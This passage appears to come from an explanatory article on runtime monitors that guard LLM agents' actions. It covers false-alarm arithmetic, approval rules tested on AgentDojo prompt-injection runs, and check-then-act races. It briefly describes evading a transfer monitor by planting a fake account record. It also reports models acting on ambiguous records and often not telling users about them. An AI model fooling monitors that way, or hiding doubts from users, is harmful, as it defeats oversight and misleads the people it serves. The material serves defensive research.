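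AgentSpec's rules work from an agent's first run and suit dangers that somebody can describe in advance. ProbGuard suits dangers that build up over several steps, but it needs recordings of similar runs (the tests used 30 per task or scenario), which don't exist for a one-off errand. It also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current conditions.

### Where the 29.3% figure comes from

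When Zheng and colleagues discuss false alarms, they cite a study in which general rules were triggered by 29.3% of harmless runs. That study is by Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They wrote five rules in temporal logic, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action. For destructive actions, the rule is:

□∀a (Destructive(a) → ◆Approved(a))

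The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier time". The other four rules cover switching off protections, moving money, sending data and changing a device's settings.

The researchers applied the rules to recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions hidden in emails and other texts are meant to hijack an agent. The rules detected 70.1% of successful attacks, but also raised alarms in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Because there were so few harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for this false-alarm rate is wide, from 22% to 38%.

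The main cause was missing information in the recordings. An AgentDojo user sends a single message at the start and can't approve steps the agent proposes later, so none of the recordings contains an approval. The rules therefore raised an alarm whenever the agent took a risky type of action, such as moving money. This happened in 79.2% of harmless banking runs, but in only 11.1% of harmless travel runs. The monitor itself relied on the false environmental assumption that approvals would appear in the log.

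The 29.3% false-alarm rate is therefore not typical of agent monitors. In another benchmark, where users and agents converse, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of recordings, so the same rules would probably raise fewer false alarms there.

A narrower rule also helped. It flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records, instead of flagging every transfer. False alarms in banking fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection of successful attacks fell only from 79% to 70%. But the narrower rule was easier to evade. When the researchers planted a line that looked like an account record and named the attacker, 94% of the transfers that the rule had flagged no longer raised an alarm. They prevented this by accepting a recipient only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made.

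### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much more accurate guard can raise mostly false alarms if false assumptions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, and 1 in 1,000 rests on a false assumption. A guard catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 5% of the others.

| | Actions | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption | 100 | 95 |
| No false assumption | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

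Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2%. In general, if p is the share of actions with a false assumption, r the share of these that the guard catches and f the share of other actions that it wrongly stops, the share of correct alarms is:

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If p, the share of actions that rest on a false assumption, is 0.1%, only about 2% of the guard's alarms would be correct even if it caught every false assumption. Reducing f, the share of other actions it wrongly stops, helps much more than catching more false assumptions. For half of the alarms to be correct, f would have to fall to about 1 in 1,000.

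Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how long the alarms take to check and how serious the prevented mistakes are. If a person needs two minutes for each alarm, the 5,090 alarms take about 170 hours, or 1.8 hours per prevented mistake. That is a good use of time if each mistake would delete somebody's home directory, but not if each one would only send an email to an old address. People may also start approving everything without reading it.

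### Reducing false alarms

One reply is to **guard only irreversible actions**. Suppose 1 in 50 of the company's actions is irreversible, and false assumptions are as common among these as elsewhere. The guard then checks 2,000 actions and raises about 102 alarms, of which about 2 are correct. That is still only 2%, but people have far fewer alarms to deal with. False assumptions behind the other actions go unchecked, but somebody can undo those actions. The company must still work out which actions are irreversible, which can depend on the circumstances. For example, moving a file is easy to undo unless it replaces another file with the same name.

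A second reply is to **check only the conditions that the action depends on**. This reduces f, as the predicate guard did. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, developed a system called ATR for agents that may wait a long time between a decision and an action. For example, an agent proposes an £80 refund for a defective product when its limit is £100, then waits for approval. ATR has recorded which facts justify the refund, and responds differently to each change:

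| Change while the agent waits | ATR's response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | Continue |
| The product turns out not to be defective | Make a new plan |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block the refund |

In tests, a guard that reacted to every new version number made the agent replan after all 84,000 harmless changes. ATR never caused needless replanning, and it let no invalid action through. However, the 210,000 test runs repeated only 15 cases, and the developers had written the conditions for each. Neither ATR nor the predicate guard solves the problem of finding out what a plan depends on.

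A third reply is to **check again before stopping**. Suppose the company's guard runs a second check before raising any alarm, with the same accuracy as the first and independent errors. It would then stop about 90 actions with false assumptions and 250 without them, so 27% of its alarms would be correct instead of 2%. It would miss about five more false assumptions than with one check. A program can often run the second check in a fraction of a second, without human involvement.

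But if both checks read the same outdated record, their errors aren't independent, and the share of correct alarms stays at 2%. The agent's own log is also a poor source for the second check. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, 2026) paused agents after they had written to a database and changed either the database or the message confirming the result. When the write had not taken effect, agents completed 28% of their tasks if they read a success message and 45% if they read a failure message. The second check should therefore query the database itself.

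### When the environment changes between the check and the action

Even a correct check can come too early, as Monday's check of the client's address did. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a program that read the record, checked every condition and then wrote its change in a separate step. When another program made its change between the check and the write, 45.5% of all test actions were unsafe, the same as with no check. When the other program's changes came at random times, at most 0.2% were unsafe, because the gap between check and write usually lasted less than a millisecond. Checking just before acting is therefore much better than not checking, but an agent that spends minutes reasoning or waiting for approval after its check leaves a much larger gap.

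A database can close the gap by checking and writing in one step. For the snapshot, the command could be:

`UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true WHERE id = 17 AND validation = 'PASSED'`

The predicate guard and the version guard both stop the command from changing anything if the snapshot has failed validation in the meantime. The version guard needs the version number that the agent was shown, and the software should record this number itself rather than have the model repeat it. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, and the guard let an unsafe action through.

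A single command may not be enough if the condition concerns another part of the database. In one test, an agent tried to delete a file while another program was registering a new use of it. Zheng and colleagues made the deletion conditional on nothing using the file, but it still went through in all 100 trials because the database checked the condition before the other program had finished. They solved this by making both programs lock the file's record first, so one had to wait for the other. The median time for a deletion rose only from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds.

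A lock on the file's record doesn't help if the condition is in a different system, as when a company keeps its refund limits in one system and issues refunds in another. Lyu and colleagues write that the system issuing the refund must then check the limit's version as well, or reserve the amount in advance. If it can do neither, they recommend blocking irreversible actions.

After a guard stops an action, the agent may simply try again. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, four small models received different messages after a justified stop:

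| What the message contained | Models tried again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition has failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition has failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

A specific message thus prevents most repeated attempts, but the guard still has to check each new one.

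Many agent tools have no equivalent of the database command. An agent can't tell an email tool to deliver a message only if the client still uses the address when it arrives. It can check the address immediately before sending, and the email tool can hold the message for a few minutes so that the consultant can cancel it. If the agent mentions its doubt before that time runs out, it has disclosed it in time, in Zhao and colleagues' terms. But when they gave 13 earlier models a way to undo their actions, 12 acted after a count showed two records, and 11 of those told the user about the second record in at most half of the runs in which they acted.
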